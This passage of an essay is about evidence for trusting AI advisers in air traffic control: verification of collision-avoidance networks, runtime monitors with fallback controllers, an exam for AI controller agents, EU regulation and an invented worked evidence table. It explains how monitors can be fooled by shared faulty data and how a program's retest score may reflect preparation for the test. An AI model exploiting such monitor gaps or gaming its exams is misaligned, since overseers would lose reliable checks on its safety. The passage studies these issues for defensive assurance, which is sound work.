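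Reluplex proved that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, for all 42 networks to which this property applied. Another property required that, when the aircraft were at very different heights, a network that had advised a gentle left turn either repeat that advice or cancel the alert. Reluplex found a case in which the network did neither.

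Ruling out particular bad answers does not show that a series of answers will keep aircraft apart. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) calculated every way an encounter could develop if the aircraft followed the networks' advice. They proved that systems modelled on ACAS X were safe provided the aircraft kept within certain limits as they manoeuvred, but relaxing those limits made unsafe encounters possible. A quarter of the pilots in the Boston data went the wrong way, so the assumption that aircraft will stay within the limits needs its own evidence.

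### Monitors and fallbacks

Engineers can also restrict what an unproven system can do. Lui Sha described one arrangement in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller normally runs the system while a simple monitor checks that a simple backup could still recover from the controller's next action. If the backup could not, it takes over before that action is carried out. Only the monitor and the backup then need the highest standard of evidence, and both can be short programs that people fully understand.

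A monitor for an air traffic adviser might project the paths of two aircraft under a range of winds and speeds and withhold any advisory that could bring them within six miles of each other. Because this check doesn't depend on how the adviser produced the advisory, an unfamiliar method is no harder to contain than a familiar one.

The monitor also raises false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 advisories are dangerous, and the monitor withholds 99% of those and 2% of the safe ones. It withholds 99 dangerous advisories and about 2,000 safe ones, and lets one dangerous advisory through. It therefore intervenes in about one case in 50, and about 95% of those interventions are false alarms. If the fallback is a controller working unaided, she needs enough time to solve the conflict and enough practice to do it well.

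A monitor also needs accurate information. If it uses the same faulty speed estimate as the adviser, it will approve a turn that both have miscalculated.

### An exam for air traffic agents

None of these methods shows whether a program controls traffic well by professional standards. In January 2026, researchers from NATS (Britain's main air traffic control company), the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute published *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, which adapts an exam taken by human trainees.

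New controllers at NATS take a five-month basic course that follows requirements set by the Civil Aviation Authority, the British regulator. They practise on about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional airspace called Medway, then sit exercises they have not seen before. The researchers rebuilt both sets in BluebirdDT, a simulation of British airspace. In 15 workshops with controllers and instructors, they decided which of the course's 39 practical objectives to apply to programs. They kept most of those on safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. They left out radio communication, because the programs send instructions directly to the simulator, and human factors such as a trainee's resilience after a mistake.

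The researchers tested two unfinished programs. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts. Falcon represents each flight as a series of points and heights, and uses an evolutionary search to adjust them until it finds safe and efficient routes.

Each program controlled traffic for three half-hour exercises. An instructor watched, wrote a report on each exercise and graded every competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. A separate certified assessor then read all the reports and judged each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Assessors use no fixed pass mark. They forgive small, isolated errors but not repeated ones, and a candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass.

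| Program and test date | Satisfactory in | Unsatisfactory in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Nothing | All four competencies |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Neither program passed. Falcon did well at coordination because its developers had made the agreed exit height a condition of every plan. In the first round, Hawk let three aircraft leave at the wrong height. Its developers then changed it to detect conflicts earlier and give exit heights more priority. In August, every aircraft left at the agreed height.

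The safety grades are the most interesting because the assessors' comments record no loss of separation for either program. Besides keeping aircraft apart, controllers are supposed to ensure separation, which means giving instructions that would keep the aircraft apart even if no further instruction followed. For example, when an aircraft has to climb through the height of another, a controller could clear it all the way up and plan to stop it in time, but a radio failure could then cause a collision. Clearing it first to a level 1,000 feet below the other aircraft avoids that risk. The assessor found six cases in which Hawk had failed to ensure separation, and one unsafe instruction.

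Counting only losses of separation would have missed all of these. It would also have proved little, since three half-hour exercises without a loss put the upper bound on the loss rate at two an hour. Instructors can learn more from the same 90 minutes because they judge technique as well as results.

### How far to trust the examiners

To check whether instructors agree with one another, the researchers had at least seven of them independently grade each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by programs. The average correlation between their scores was 0.59, far above what chance would produce, and their grades were about as consistent for programs as for trainees. The researchers call this strong agreement, but a correlation of 0.59 still leaves plenty of room for instructors to differ, which is a good reason to have a separate assessor. Instructors could also agree and all miss the same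 fault.

They also compared BluebirdDT with recordings from the college's own simulator. Its average errors in the three exercises were at most 0.26 nautical miles sideways and 37 feet in height. For 92% to 100% of aircraft, the errors stayed within 2.5 miles and 500 feet, which instructors thought unlikely to change the conflicts, and the researchers checked the rest by hand. This is good evidence that the programs were given the same exam as the trainees, but weaker evidence about real aircraft, because it compares one simulator with another.

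### Would it catch a failure that no trainee would have?

Three exercises can be enough to judge a trainee because instructors know how people tend to fail, but a program may fail in other ways, as KataGo did. The exam is good for finding failures that trainees also have, such as relying on a later instruction. It could easily miss a failure that depends on a detail no instructor would think to vary, such as the aircraft's callsigns or the map's orientation.

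Instructors may also mark down methods that are safe but unusual. In the individual exercises of the first round, Hawk scored higher than Falcon for controlling. The researchers attribute this to Hawk's expert rules, which produce recognisable techniques, whereas Falcon tends to choose highly optimised paths over orderly, repeatable ones. The grade therefore partly measures strategic conformance. Instructors have reason to value order because another controller may have to take over the traffic. But it would help if they recorded separately whether a manoeuvre was unsafe, hard to take over or just unfamiliar.

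Hawk's improvement also calls for some caution, because it may partly reflect preparation for this test rather than a better controller. Its developers had read detailed comments on its first attempt, and the second seems to have used the same three exercises.

Some extra tests would be useful for a program, though pointless for a trainee. Testers could rotate or mirror the map, rename the aircraft and delay the start by a few seconds, then check that the program still finds a safe plan. They could also repeat each exercise thousands of times with different winds and pilot delays, and run a second program to search for traffic situations the first one handles badly. Instructors would then need to study only the failures.

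Some of these tests need a different simulator. Kent and colleagues designed Agent Mallard to reject any plan that would let aircraft come too close together during 15 minutes without radio contact, which is roughly what the assessors wanted from Hawk and Falcon. But Mallard runs this check in BluebirdDT, the same simulator its examiners would use to grade it. If BluebirdDT predicted climbs wrongly, the error could affect both the plan and the grade.

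Even passing the basic course would not qualify an AI system to control traffic, because the course is only the first stage of a controller's training. Human trainees need much more training before they handle real traffic alone.

### What regulators ask for

As of December 2026, no finished European rulebook sets out the evidence that an AI adviser for air traffic control would need, though three sets of documents cover parts of that evidence.

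| | Status in December 2026 | What it asks about explanation |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's guidance and proposed rules | Guidance available; first proposal published, second still to come | As much as the safety and operational context requires |
| ARP6983/ED-324, the SAE and EUROCAE standard | Draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 | Mostly concerned with how developers build and check the system; human factors have a separate draft report |
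| EU AI Act | In force, but the main duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Users must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately |

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in setting out what to ask of an applicant. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) recommends evidence in proportion to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. A tool may need no separate approval if somebody fully and independently verifies everything it produces. EASA also recommends that regulators ask whether the tests covered abnormal and extreme conditions, and whether the operator's expected role is realistic. It warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

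Most of this is still guidance. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) published a new draft of its technical guidance, which for the first time covers reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and systems that may operate with no person present.

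Engineers also need an agreed way to meet such requirements. Conventional aviation software standards call for developers to trace each piece of code to a requirement, which nobody can do for trained weights. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on an alternative since 2019. It released a draft for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The committee then hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The date has since slipped to 31 December, and the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft.

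The same page lists June 2027 as the date for a separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. Systems trained this way will therefore be among the last to get a standard, even though they are the most likely to use unfamiliar methods. AlphaZero, for example, learned by trial and error to play chess moves that grandmasters would not have chosen.

The AI Act covers many kinds of product. For high-risk systems, Article 15 requires robustness against errors, for example through backup plans, and an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. It sets no numerical thresholds. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, override it and stop it. Article 13 requires that users can interpret its output. None of these articles requires a provider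 to use a method that people would recognise or could follow step by step.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, which were due to start in August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. The Act affects civil aviation indirectly, because the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. Those requirements would therefore apply to an air traffic adviser mainly through EASA's work.

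The amended law also redefines a safety component as a part whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks, or whose failure endangers people or property. The European Union added that systems meant only for user assistance or efficiency do not have a safety purpose. The second half of the definition should still cover a conflict adviser, even if a company describes it in those terms, because recommending a wrong turn could put two aircraft on a collision course.

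In all three approaches, explanation is meant to help people use a system properly. A stated separation of six miles might be enough for a controller with seconds to act, but an accident investigator would need far more. Regulators also accept that explanation has limits. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* lists limits to human comprehension as a problem developers must cope with, alongside robustness and unintended functions.

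### Evidence for one advisory tool

Suppose a control centre wants a tool that proposes heading changes for pairs of cruising aircraft. It expects a million advisories a year. It decides that no more than one in 100,000 may reach a controller if following it would bring the aircraft within five miles of each other. The centre might collect the following evidence, with invented results:

| Question | Test | Result |
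|---|---|---|
| Does the tool stay within its intended use? | 3,000 simulated cases outside its permitted airspace, traffic or weather | It switches itself off every time, so the upper bound is one lapse in 1,000 |
| Is its advice safe? | 300,000 conflicts sampled from several years of traffic, with varied winds and pilot delays and the monitor running | No dangerous advisory appears, so the upper bound is one in 100,000 |
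| Where does it fail? | An automated search for bad cases, including rotated and mirrored traffic | Developers correct each failure or exclude those conditions, then repeat the tests above |
| Does the monitor work? | 3,000 dangerous advisories that testers insert | It withholds them all, so the upper bound is one miss in 1,000 |
| Does the simulator match reality? | Six months of running beside live traffic with its advice hidden | Flight paths fall within the errors that the simulation allowed for |
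| Do controllers follow wrong advice? | 60 controllers each receive one dangerous advisory after 100 sound ones | 12 follow it, so over-reliance is 20% |
| Do they reject right advice? | The same 60 controllers and their 6,000 sound advisories | They reject 1,500, so under-reliance is 25% |
| Does the tool help? | The same controllers work similar traffic without it | They keep aircraft apart at least as well with the tool, and have time to spare |

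The centre can then combine the results to estimate that, out of a million advisories, up to 10 dangerous ones would reach controllers, who would follow about 2. With only 60 controllers in the trial, the true rate of over-reliance could be anywhere from about 12% to 32%, so controllers could also follow 3 of the 10. The rate might be even higher at work, because people in a trial expect something to go wrong, while controllers at work might see only sound advice for years. For this reason, each controller in the trial first gets a long run of good advisories.

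Controllers would also reject about 250,000 sound advisories a year. Most of these rejections may be harmless, since a controller can often find another safe turn. The centre should check how controllers resolved those conflicts and how much time they had left, and count a rejection as dangerous only if the controller's solution was worse than the advisory.

Once the tool is in use, the centre has to keep recording the tool's errors and controllers' responses. If the developers retrain it, they need to repeat the tests of its advice. If the new version gives noticeably different advice, they also need to repeat the tests with controllers.

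Suppose the new version's turns look more like the controllers' own. Under-reliance falls to 15%, but over-reliance rises to 40%, because controllers examine familiar-looking advice less closely. Each year they accept about 850,000 sound advisories instead of 750,000, but they could also follow 4 dangerous ones instead of 2.
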